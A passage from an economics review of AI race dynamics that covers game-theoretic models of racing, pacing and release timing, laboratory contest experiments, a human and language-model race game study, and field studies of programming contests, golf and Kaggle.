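When the agreed date comes, a firm can stop as promised or carry on until it has confirmed that its rival stopped. Carrying on raises the firm's payoff by 0.44 if the rival never stops, which is the likely case. If the rival is rational, carrying on lowers the firm's payoff, because the danger continues until the confirmation arrives. When confirmation takes four years, the firm gets 4.1 instead of 10, a large enough loss to make stopping the better choice on average. When it takes one year, the firm gets 6.9, so carrying on becomes the better choice for both firms and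 neither stops.

At a six-month detection delay, a firm gains by stopping first, since a rational rival would soon follow. Cutting the delay from four years to one therefore makes disaster certain, and cutting it further to six months gives the firms some chance of avoiding it. That chance may be small, because at 8.3% trust the result guarantees only that two rational firms race forever at most about 90% of the time. At 50% trust, that upper limit is below 1%.

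In this example, transparency does harm only when trust is between about 7% and 12%. With a hazard of 60%, the same formulas give a range of 34% to 42%. When trust is above the range, faster detection only helps. A programme that lets AI developers monitor one another would therefore be most likely to backfire if it were slow and the developers had little confidence in each other.

### Slowing down without stopping

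A firm that can resume development later has more options than one that must stop for good. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a second paper by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose their speed at every moment, from a pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a fraction $g$ of full speed, and disaster is possible only while the more advanced firm is ahead of that knowledge. Firms that slow down enough to stay level with it run no risk.

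The simplest case has a constant hazard, $\lambda$, whenever technology is ahead of safety. If two level firms race, their profits grow at the rate $\alpha-\beta$, because each one's progress partly cancels the other's. If they pace, profits grow at only $g(\alpha-\beta)$, but there is no hazard. Per dollar of current profit, the two paths are worth

$$\text{racing: }\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda}\qquad\qquad\text{pacing: }\frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)}$$

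Pacing is worth at least as much when $\lambda\ge(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$. Below that level, either firm could do better by racing, so lasting restraint is impossible.

A higher cutoff, $(1-g)\alpha$, determines whether racing forever can also be an equilibrium. It contains $\alpha$ instead of $\alpha-\beta$ because a leader that slows down alone loses its profit growth while its rival keeps advancing. With $\alpha$ at 50%, $\beta$ at 25% and $g$ at 0.6, the cutoffs are 10% and 20% a year. Between 10% and 20%, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects of the other. Above 20%, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

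Faster safety progress favours restraint because a firm then has to slow down less to be safe. If $g$ rises to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 5% and 10%. A leader that starts slightly ahead of safety may pause and let its rival catch up, but one that starts far ahead would have to wait so long that it prefers to keep racing.

The model then adds hidden internal capability. A firm's new technology stays hidden from its rival for a fixed period before deployment, and it earns money and creates risk only once deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up can therefore build a lead before its rival responds. Pacing continues only if the threat of a later race outweighs the value of that lead.

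For the constant-hazard example with a discount rate of 30%, the paper's condition gives the following limits on secrecy.

| Hazard when ahead of safety | Longest secret period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 10% a year | Pacing fails even without secrecy |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |
| 18% | 9 years |
| 20% or more | Any period |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger is barely large enough to make restraint worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside AI companies to shorten the secret period. In their model, more transparency never hurts, because both firms are known to be rational and each can speed up again if the other cheats. But the model leaves out danger from technology that a company uses only internally.

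### What a month's delay must be worth

Gan estimates how much competition might speed up AI development in one scenario. The scenario begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before it reaches each level of capability.

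The value of a month, $V$, is how much arriving a month later reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the total hazard over the whole period. If $V$ is 1%, the reduction is 0.01. With $N$ labs, a month's delay by one lab reduces the cumulative hazard by only $V/N$, because that lab's research accounts for only $1/N$ of the total.

Against this, the lab loses $r$, the monthly discount rate, and some of its chance of winning the commercial prize. Let $\pi$ be the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Let $\kappa$ measure how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds. The lost chance then costs $\kappa\pi(N-1)/N$, as a fraction of the lab's expected payoff. The lab accepts the delay if $V/N$ covers both losses, which means that $V$ must reach a hurdle of

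$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi$$

With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, $\kappa$ at 7.5% and $\pi$ at one half, the hurdle is 8.3% a month. It has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 points, which is all that a common rule for the three labs would have to consider.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because each lab ignores the danger that its speed creates for the others.
- The contest adds 7.5 points, because a lab that delays becomes less likely to win the prize.

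The table shows what happens if one or both of the last two parts disappear.

| Case | Computing used for capability research | Months to the end of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest without the hazard externality | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Hazard externality without the contest | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Replacing the race with a common rule cuts the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest accounts for 63 points of that reduction, or 91%, if it is done first, but only 39% if it is done after removing the hazard externality. The two orders average 65%, though no single share is correct because the two causes reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the hazard it creates gives winning three times as much relative weight as a lab that counts all of it.

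The 18 months and the 75% risk are assumptions, like the division of computing, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chooses $\kappa$ so that racing labs settle on the assumed 50% research share. The 7.5 points attributed to the contest are therefore whatever the other two parts don't explain. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share of the gap falls to 69% when it is removed first and 20% when it is removed second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality then explains more than the contest.

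The fit fails if the full-speed period is shorter than about 13 months or the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, because no value of $\kappa$ then leads labs to choose a 50% research share. At a risk of 10%, a month's delay is worth only 0.63%, less than the 0.75% hurdle from discounting and the hazard externality alone, so labs would go beyond a 50% share even without a contest. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers put the median risk at 5% to 10%, although those estimates do not assume development at full speed. Readers who accept the survey figures have reason to put little weight on the contest's share.

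Noisier outcomes slow these labs sharply. Halving $\kappa$, so that a head start matters half as much, lowers the research share from 50% to 8% and the risk from 75% to 49%. Doubling $\kappa$ raises the share to its maximum of 95% and the risk to 81%.

If adding labs doesn't change the total hazard at a given research share, two labs would devote 11% of their computing to research and run a 53% risk, while four or five labs would devote the maximum share.

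If labs immediately published every capability finding, the contest would end, and this could slow them as much as a common rule. The hazard externality would also disappear, because each lab's research would advance every lab equally, and each would weigh the full hazard against the full benefit of arriving sooner. In practice, publication comes with delays and leaves some research private, which would bring back part of the contest. Publication would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. Publishing findings is a much stronger step than letting rivals see how fast a lab is moving, which leaves any lead intact.

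Restraint by one lab achieves much less. If one lab cuts its research share to 0.06%, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as a common rule would bring. Gan concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold. But the labs in this model choose one speed for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its promise. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* allows such punishment, which is why voluntary pacts can last in its model.

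### Releasing too early or too late

Competition can also affect when a firm releases a finished product. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it first and perhaps release it later. A release reveals whether the system is safe. If it isn't, the firm withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. A firm that releases a safe system first keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives. A failure is less severe here than in the models above because it does not end the industry.

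Suppose a safe system earns 100 in each of two periods, shared if both firms are active, and an unsafe one costs its owner 500, or 250 each if both firms release at once. A system has a 20% chance of being unsafe, and testing would show for certain whether it is. An early release by a single firm loses 20 on average in its first period, so the firms would jointly do better to test. But suppose the first mover keeps 80% of the market and the two systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Each firm's payoffs are then as follows.

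| | Rival releases now | Rival tests first |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | 44 |
| Test first | 16 | 40 |

A firm gains by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both firms therefore release now and get 30 each, although they would get 40 each if both tested first.

Similar systems make a race more likely because, when one is safe, the other usually is too. Each firm then expects to face a competitor later and has more to gain from arriving first. If the systems' risks were independent here, a firm would prefer to test when its rival tested, by a margin of 48 to 47.2, and to release when its rival released. Both firms could then end up testing, or both could release early, and Choi and colleagues attribute early release in such cases to fear of missing out.

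The opposite mistake happens when testing is unreliable and a firm can learn from its rival's release. In an example with the same earnings and costs, the first mover keeps only 60% of the market, the chance that both systems are unsafe rises to 25%, and testing detects only 70% of unsafe systems. The firms are now jointly better off releasing early. Each expects 12.5 if both release now, but only about 5.6 if both test first, because they will sometimes still release unsafe systems after testing.

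Yet neither firm releases. If its rival releases, a firm gets 30 by waiting and 12.5 by releasing too. If its rival waits, a firm that releases loses 5, because it bears the whole cost of the experiment and then gives up 40% of the market to the rival that learned from it.

Choi and colleagues find that, for a given first-mover advantage, firms release too early when the risk is fairly low, too late when it is higher, and not at all in the first period when it is higher still. At that highest level of risk, competition causes no distortion, because firms acting together would also wait. Firms that release slowly may just be waiting for someone else to take the risk, so slow releases are not good evidence that competition has made firms more careful.

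### Whether a shared disaster cancels out

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, claims that the risk of a disaster that would hurt the winner and the loser equally has no effect on the race to artificial general intelligence. It compares being the first to deploy with letting a rival deploy.

Suppose that deployment costs 10 and is safe with a probability of 80%, that the winner gets the whole value $V$, and that a disaster costs each side 1,000. The payoffs are

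$$\text{deploying first: }0.8V-200-10\qquad\qquad\text{letting the rival deploy: }-200$$

The expected disaster loss of 200 appears on both sides and cancels out, so deploying first is better once $V$ exceeds 12.5, even if the disaster would cause a loss of 10,000. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when $V$ exceeds 262.5. Between these two values, a developer deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The paper calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

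The algebra is correct, but the result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the developer doesn't. If one side's restraint meant that nobody deployed, waiting would be worth zero instead of −200. The developer would then deploy only above 262.5, and a worse disaster would raise that threshold. The paper defends its assumption on the grounds that the race is already under way. It also cites an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the first mover's advantage.

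The cancellation also requires both sides to be equally safe. If the developer believes that its own system has an 81% chance of being safe and its rival's has an 80% chance, the extra percentage point of safety is worth 10, which offsets the whole cost of deployment. In that case, greater fear of disaster makes the developer more eager to deploy. If it believes instead that its rival's system is safer by one point, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 25, and a worse disaster would raise it further. A liability that only the deploying side must pay would not cancel either, although nobody could collect it after a disaster that destroyed everything.

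In Fudenberg and Koh's first model, a firm facing a rival that never stops does better to keep racing however great the hazard, because stopping gives up profit without removing the danger. But when rational firms can see each other stop, a greater hazard shortens the race. In the market-share example, doubling the initial hazard from 20% to 40% cuts the upper bound on the race's length from 3.5 years to 1.7.

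In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, only the more advanced technology creates danger, so a leader can reduce the hazard by slowing down, even if its rival keeps racing, until the rival catches up. In Gan's model, each lab's speed adds to the total hazard, so a lab that slows down always removes some danger, though it counts only a third of the benefit. A developer therefore disregards the disaster completely only when its restraint would neither slow its rivals nor reduce the total danger.

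Fudenberg and Koh do describe a different way in which greater danger can prolong a race. Suppose that stopping does not end the hazard, because the technology already built stays dangerous. A firm then compares its profit growth with

$$\frac{\text{annual increase in the hazard}}{r+\text{current hazard}}$$

If the hazard rises by two percentage points a year and the discount rate is 10%, a firm needs profit growth of 10% a year to continue when the current hazard is 10%, but only 4% when it is 40%. A firm whose profits would grow by 6% a year therefore stops at the lower hazard and continues at the higher one, where it has less expected future profit to lose.

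## Laboratory experiments on contests and races

In a laboratory contest, the experimenter sets the prize, the rule for winning and what each contestant knows, so the equilibrium is known in advance. The experimenter also sees exactly how much everyone spends. Outside the laboratory, a company that spends heavily may be overspending, or it may expect a larger prize than outsiders do. An experimenter can distinguish between these explanations and can change one condition at a time.

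The subjects, however, are volunteers who play for a few pounds or dollars, often with money the experimenter has given them. They have no investors or boards, and no experiment can make them fear a real catastrophe. Experiments are therefore better evidence of whether behaviour moves in the predicted direction than of how much an AI company would spend.

### Spending above the equilibrium

In the first lottery-contest experiment (Millner and Pratt, 1989), pairs of people competed for 8 dollars. In equilibrium each would have spent 2 dollars, but on average they spent significantly more. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, reviewed 30 such studies and found significant overspending in 28 of them. The median excess was 72%, and among the 28 studies the excess ranged from 10% to 256%. An excess of 72% would raise total spending in the two-firm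 lottery for 100 million dollars from 50 million to 86 million.

The number of contestants accounts for part of this range. Sheremeta describes an experiment by Lim and colleagues in which people overspent by 30% with two contestants, 61% with four and 230% with nine. For a prize of 100, those percentages correspond to the following amounts.

| Contestants | Each spends in equilibrium | Each spent on average | Total spent |
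|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 32.5 | 65 |
| 4 | 18.8 | 30.2 | 121 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 32.6 | 293 |

In theory, each contestant spends less as more rivals join. In the experiment, subjects each spent nearly a third of the prize's value however many rivals they had, so nine subjects together spent almost three times its value.

Mistaken beliefs about rivals cannot explain these averages. If a contestant expects its rivals to spend a total of $Y$, the most profitable amount to spend is

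$$\sqrt{100\,Y}-Y$$

This is at most 25 for any $Y$. The limit is the same for contestants who overestimate the effect of their own effort, as in *Overconfidence in Tullock contests*. Subjects who spent more than 25 must therefore have made errors in their own choices or wanted something besides the money.

There is evidence for both. In one of Sheremeta's own experiments, groups of four competed for a prize of 120, where equilibrium spending is 22.5 each. Subjects spent 29.3 on average when they could spend up to 60, and 21.0 when the limit was 40. Choosing at random would have given averages of 30 and 20. Errors also cost little in a lottery contest. In the two-firm example, a firm that spends 50 instead of 25 while its rival spends 25 still keeps two thirds of its expected profit.

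But errors probably don't explain all of the overspending. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) revisits the same 30 contests and reports that overspending first rises and then falls as the money subjects are given increases relative to the prize. Random errors alone would not obviously produce that fall.

Sheremeta tested whether people enjoy winning for its own sake by offering subjects a prize worth nothing. More than 40% of them still paid to compete for it, and those who spent more on it also tended to spend more when the prize was real. Some may have paid because they thought the experimenter expected it. A fixed pleasure in winning also fits the table poorly, since it would have to be worth 30 with two contestants and 230 with nine. In other experiments, many people cared about earning more than their rivals, which also raises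 spending.

Another proposed explanation is that people overestimate small chances of winning. This could contribute to overspending in large groups, but not in pairs, because people also underestimate large chances. With a standard estimate of the distortion, each of two contestants would spend only 13% of the prize instead of 25%.

Some conditions reduce overspending. People spend less when they have earned the money they are risking, or when they receive it gradually instead of all at once. They also spend closer to the equilibrium when the prize is divided in proportion to spending than when a draw picks one winner, even though both rules give the same average profit for the same spending. Firms may therefore overspend less in an AI market where several of them earn money than in a race for one dominant position. When two contestants can talk to each other, they usually agree to spend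 almost nothing, but competition law would often forbid companies to do the same.

In all-pay auctions, overspending is common with three or more contestants but less consistent with two. *An experimental investigation of overdissipation in the all pay auction* reports that overspending shrinks with repetition but disappears only if subjects also have another way to participate actively in the experiment. AI developers get few repetitions because each attempt at the frontier takes months and is very expensive.

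In rank-order tournaments, average effort is usually close to the equilibrium level, and the survey by Dechenaux and colleagues found less overspending in them than in the other two forms of contest. A contest that depends on effort and luck therefore does not automatically lead to overspending, and the experiments provide no single overspending percentage to add to a model of AI investment.

Contest theory predicts the direction of effects better than the amounts people spend. In his 2018 review, Sheremeta concludes that most of the directional predictions hold even though participants overspend. These include the discouragement effect and the prediction that larger prizes raise effort.

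### What contestants know about their rivals

In laboratory all-pay auctions between unequal contestants, weaker ones hold back when they can see the gap in strength. This supports the predicted discouragement effect, in which a known leader deters its rivals, at least when the highest spender is certain to win.

When contestants know only their own strength, their spending varies more than theory predicts. Müller and Schotter (2010) found that weak contestants tended to drop out, while strong ones put in more effort than predicted. In equilibrium, secrecy should keep more weak contestants active, but people who judge themselves weak may give up even when they cannot see a stronger rival. These experiments do not show whether secrecy raises total spending by the predicted fifth, because that would require comparing the same contest with strengths hidden and with strengths public.

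Contestants overspend considerably less when they don't know how many rivals they have and may turn out to have none. The experiments with larger groups are a better guide to how a developer behaves when it knows it has several serious rivals.

There is less experimental evidence on multi-stage races than on single-round contests. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested a version of Harris and Vickers' model with paid subjects and found only limited support for it. Contrary to the model, leaders did not always invest more than followers. The prediction that close rivals compete hardest therefore has better support in single-round contests than in multi-stage races, which it was meant to describe.

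### Who chooses to compete

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, designed a market that could support only a few firms. Between 12 and 16 people decided at the same time whether to enter. The top-ranked entrants, up to a stated capacity of two, four, six or eight, shared 50 dollars, and every other entrant lost 10 dollars. With a capacity of two, the best entrant earned 33 dollars and the second 17. Seven entrants would then break even as a group, since the five losers would lose the 50 dollars that the two winners gained.

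In some rounds chance decided the ranking, and in others skill at puzzles or trivia did. Subjects learned after each round how many people had entered, but they did not learn their skill rankings until the end. More of them entered when skill mattered. This increase was largest among people who had volunteered after hearing that skill would affect their earnings, and as a group these entrants often lost money.

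Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. People thought about their own ability but forgot that the others had volunteered because they were confident too. The founders of an AI company may similarly overlook that their rivals also believed they could build a frontier model. The experiment supports the prediction that overconfidence increases entry, but participants could not choose how much to spend, so it could not test whether overconfident firms together spend more than the prize is worth.

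Morgan and colleagues studied entry and spending together in an experiment published in 2012. Each subject could join a lottery contest or take an outside option. A larger prize drew in more contestants and raised their spending, as the free-entry formula predicts. The formula also predicts that entry will stop before contestants earn less than they could elsewhere, but Sheremeta lists this experiment among those in which contestants spent so much that they lost money on average. People therefore respond to the size of the prize without anticipating how expensive the contest will become.

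Ability does not reliably predict who enters, either. In an experiment by Niederle and Vesterlund, men chose to compete in a tournament significantly more often than women, although the two groups performed about equally well. Entrants may therefore differ from non-entrants more in how much they like to compete than in how likely they are to win.

### A race between speed and safety

The experiments on safety use a game from *To regulate or not*, by The Anh Han and colleagues. Two developers race to complete $W$ steps and win a prize $B$. In each round, a developer can work safely, at a cost, and complete one step, or work unsafely and complete $s > 1$ steps. Each round also brings a small benefit from intermediate products. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability $p$ of a setback that wipes out its earnings. If it works unsafely half the time, the probability is $p/2$.

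The theoretical analysis is evolutionary. Developers copy strategies that have earned more and occasionally try others, rather than calculating the best move. The results for a short race, in which the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way, follow from four average payoffs per round.

| Developer | Safe rival | Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | $\dfrac{B}{2W}$ | about 0 |
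| Unsafe | $(1-p)\dfrac{sB}{W}$ | $(1-p)\dfrac{sB}{2W}$ |

Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones if $1>(1-p)s$, or

$$p>1-\frac1s$$

But safety spreads by imitation only if it also earns more against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. Adding up each row gives the condition $1>3s(1-p)$, or

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}$$

If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development is better for both developers by the model's measure of welfare. Above 78%, developers choose safety without regulation. In between, both would be better off working safely, but unsafe development spreads.

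The length of the race changes the value of the prize per round. A prize of 10,000 is worth 100 a round in a race of 100 rounds, but only 0.01 a round in a race of a million. In very long races, the benefits earned along the way outweigh the prize, and developers may then be more cautious than is best for society.

Safety can also depend on which developers compete with each other. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2022) simulated the game on networks where each developer competes only with its neighbours. Arranging developers on a regular grid changed little, but unsafe work fell sharply when a few developers had far more connections than the rest. That result probably has limited relevance to the frontier, where a handful of companies all compete with one another.

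### How people played the race

In July 2026, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han published *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, which reports an experiment based on this game. They recruited participants online, paired them and told them each represented a company in a technological race. Safe work advanced a player by 1 step and unsafe work by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth 2 pounds, and players also earned a small amount each round.

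| Player's choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

Only the winner, or players who tied for first, risked a setback, which would cost them everything they had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had worked unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. Two players who always worked safely would each expect to earn 59 units, while two who always worked unsafely would each expect 61 units at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%.

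Even at the highest risk, though, a player could gain from a single unsafe round. In a nine-round race against a rival that always works safely, one unsafe round is enough to win by half a step. When the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that round carries a 10% risk, and the player expects about 99 units instead of 59. As in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, players are tempted to give up a little safety because the higher score always wins.

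Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main hypotheses, and the data supported neither. They expected less unsafe work at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but the rates were almost identical. They also expected participants' attitudes to risk, measured before the race with a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour, but found no significant relationship.

The researchers added the 10% condition later. Unsafe work was more common in that condition, but the difference was modest and no longer significant in the regressions. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the evolutionary model for this experiment, and the model makes much sharper predictions.

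| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted by the model | Unsafe choices by participants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The participants' figures leave out the first round. The model fits the data better when the developers in it imitate success only weakly and often choose strategies at random. But with that much randomness, it explains little about why participants worked unsafely.

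### Copying a rival and falling behind

After the main hypotheses failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that people worked unsafely more often after their opponent had done so. Across four regressions, an unsafe last move by the opponent was associated with an increase of 0.607 to 0.863 in the log-odds of an unsafe choice, which would raise a 50% chance to between 65% and 70%.

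The size of this effect depends on the method. In the type of regression the researchers had planned in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others, the coefficient fell to 0.282 and narrowly missed the usual standard of significance ($p=0.057$). Part of the apparent copying may therefore reflect differences between pairs. If players do copy each other, they may copy restraint as well as unsafe work. The pacing agreements in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* rely on responses of this kind.

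The evidence that falling behind causes unsafe work is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In the most detailed regression, the coefficient for a one-step lead was −0.296 ($p=0.048$), which would lower a 50% chance of unsafe work to about 43%. Without the player's first-round choice in the regression, the coefficient was −0.238 and not significant. In two simpler regressions it was positive, so leaders were if anything slightly more likely to work unsafely.

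The coefficient of −0.296 applies only when both players had worked safely in the previous round. Adding the regression's other coefficients gives about +0.17 if the player had worked unsafely but the opponent had not, and +0.21 if both had. Players who had just worked unsafely were therefore more likely to do so again if they were ahead. However, unsafe work itself creates a lead, so reckless players tend to end up in front. Giving players random head starts would be a better way to test how being ahead affects their choices.

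The theoretical prediction that laggards cut more corners is plausible, but this experiment supports it only tentatively. The experiment could not test the predictions about secrecy, because both players always saw each other's moves, progress and accumulated risk. It also did not include a shared disaster. A loser was completely safe from setbacks, which gave players a reason to stay slightly behind at high risk. No developer would have that reason if a rival's AI threatened everyone.

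### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game and compared them with the human participants. Over the first five rounds, people worked unsafely 56% of the time. Among seven models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22% and 33%.

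A model could have an average close to the human one and still play differently from people. GPT-5.4-nano averaged 54%, but its opponent's last move, the best predictor of human choices, was a weak predictor of its next move. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. People used all eleven, while each model used fewer. Three mostly safe patterns accounted for 95% of GPT-5-nano's games, and two patterns accounted for all of Claude Opus 5's.

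The models also responded differently to risk. As the maximum risk rose from 10% to 60% and then 90%, Gemini 3 Flash's share of unsafe choices fell from 100% to 72% and then 54%, while GPT-5-nano's stayed between 12% and 15%. Gemini 3 Flash's behaviour is closer than human behaviour to the prediction that higher private risk encourages safety, though still far from the sharp switch in the evolutionary model.

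Instructions had a much larger effect. Telling a model that it represented an executive who liked risk, instead of one who avoided it, raised its rate of unsafe work by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured risk attitude was almost unrelated to unsafe work. The comparison is not exact, because the instruction prescribes a model's behavior, whereas the gamble only measures a person's existing preference. But it shows how easily a simulation can produce whatever level of recklessness its designer describes.

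Some models may not have understood the race well enough for their choices to count as strategy. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected payoffs only 17%. When the researchers gave it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe work rose from 52% to 61%, although the rules had not changed.

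GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano worked unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose steadily with group size, but the payoffs also changed with group size, so these results are a poor test of whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

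## Field studies of contests outside AI

Contestants outside the laboratory choose to take part and often have money, jobs or reputations at stake. But contests with many rivals or a strong leader usually differ from others in other ways too, such as bigger prizes or harder tasks. A good field study therefore needs something that changes the competition but not the task. Economists have looked for such changes in programming contests, professional golf, prediction contests and structural biology.

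### More rivals for the same problem

TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, gives several hundred people the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. It divides them into virtual rooms of up to 20, and they compete for rank and prizes mainly within their own room. Some people register but don't turn up, so rooms working on the same problem differ in size largely by accident. In *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011) used these differences to study 9,661 contests held between 2001 and 2007, allowing for the skill of the people in each room.

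Each additional rival lowered the average score in a room by about 4.6 points, or 1.6% of the mean. At that rate, going from 15 contestants to 20 would lower the average score by about 8%, while the lottery formula predicts that each contestant would spend 24% less. Scores don't measure spending, so only the direction of the two changes can be compared, and both are decreases. The laboratory subjects, however, did not spend less when they faced more rivals.

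The best score in each room barely changed with the size of the room. Competitors seem to have tried a little less hard in larger rooms, but a larger room also had more chances of producing an exceptional solution. Which effect was stronger depended on how uncertain the route to a solution was. TopCoder labels its problems by field, such as geometry or graph theory, and problems from a single field usually have a standard method. In one such problem, about stacking playing cards, 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. A basketball problem that combined three fields had no obvious method, and only 47 of the 338 people who opened it solved it.

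| Effect of one more rival | Problems from one field | Problems from several fields |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

The 2.2-point gain is small relative to the statistical uncertainty in the estimates behind it, so the safer conclusion is that extra rivals stop hurting the best result when nobody knows which approach will work.

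These averages also combine different responses from strong and weak contestants. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti (2015) studied 755 contests with random assignment and found that most contestants did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects an earlier model in which everyone reduces effort, explains that experts may try harder because they expect the best of a larger group of rivals to perform better. The entry of new AI developers might likewise discourage weaker firms and lead the strongest to try harder.

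Like these programmers, frontier developers work on problems that have no standard method. But a programmer with 75 minutes can only concentrate harder, whereas a developer can raise billions of dollars. Another difference is that only about a third of TopCoder's contests offered cash. The study also measures how additional entrants affect a contest, not what attracts them, so it can't show whether uncertainty about the leader brings more firms into a race.

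### A dominant golfer

*Quitters Never Win* (2011), by the economist Jennifer Brown, uses professional golf to test what happens when everyone knows who the strongest contestant is. It treats a golf tournament as a rank-order tournament with Tiger Woods as the favourite, and compares other golfers' scores in tournaments he entered with their scores in tournaments he missed.

With Woods in the field, other golfers took about 0.8 more strokes over four rounds, according to Scientific American's *Tiger Woods Made Other Golfers Worse*. Four rounds take roughly 280 strokes, so their scores were about 0.3% worse, although a single stroke can decide a tournament. The Sports Economist's *The Superstar Effect* quotes the abstract of Brown's working paper, which attributes the 0.8 strokes to the more skilled players and reports no apparent effect on weaker ones. That fits the theory, since a golfer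 with little chance of first place loses little when a favourite enters. Brown estimated that Woods would have earned 48.4 million dollars between 1999 and 2006, instead of 54.5 million, if his rivals had played as well as usual, according to *Tiger Woods' superstar status hobbled the competition* (2011).

Woods chose which tournaments to enter, and he may have preferred harder courses, where everyone scores worse. Brown's results make this a less likely explanation for his rivals' worse scores, because the effect grew during his winning streaks and disappeared during his slumps, while a course's difficulty doesn't depend on how well he is playing. She also found no sign that rivals lost strokes by taking more risks and, as Kellogg Insight reports, no statistically significant evidence that Woods intimidated them. She concluded that they tried less hard.

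Later researchers have questioned the result. Guryan, Kroft and Notowidigdo (2009) used the tour's nearly random grouping of players and found no evidence that golfers played worse when they were in the same group as Woods. This is strong evidence against intimidation from playing alongside him but much weaker evidence against discouragement, because every golfer in the tournament was competing with Woods for the prize money, whether or not they played in his group. Some economists nevertheless take the finding as a reason to doubt that his presence mattered at all.

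Brown's study therefore moderately supports the discouragement effect. A clear leader in AI might similarly reduce the efforts of its closest rivals, and a few disappointing models from the leader might be enough to revive those efforts. The size of the effect in golf cannot be applied to AI, because golfers had already paid for their training and travel before play began, and a tour organiser had set the prizes. An AI laggard can still cancel a data centre or persuade investors that the market has room for a second firm.

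### A public leaderboard

In many contests, the organiser decides whether contestants can see the ranking. Lemus and Marshall (2021), in *Dynamic Tournament Design*, studied this choice on Kaggle, an online platform where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. Kaggle scores each submission on part of the test data and immediately posts the result on a leaderboard. It bases the final ranking on the rest of the data, so the leaderboard is informative but not conclusive. The eventual winner finished in the leaderboard's top three in about 79% of contests.

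The 57 contests in the study had an average of 894 teams and an average prize of about 30,000 dollars. Because all of them had a leaderboard, the researchers estimated a model of when teams submit again and when they quit, then used it to simulate the same contests with the rankings hidden. In these simulations, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by about 21% and the best score by 1.7%, but it lowered the best score in about a fifth of the contests.

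In the two-stage lottery described earlier, hiding the score instead raised spending, because laggards kept competing. Kaggle's weaker teams may behave the same way. In the simulations, they made more submissions when the ranking was hidden, though the difference was not statistically significant. Stronger teams made fewer. A strong team that sees only its own scores stops when they seem good enough, and may not realise that a rival has overtaken it.

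The actual contests show a similar split. After a submission that clearly raised the top score, total submissions fell by about 2%, but teams that finished in the top ten submitted about 5% more. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because teams that keep trying are more likely to finish in the top ten.

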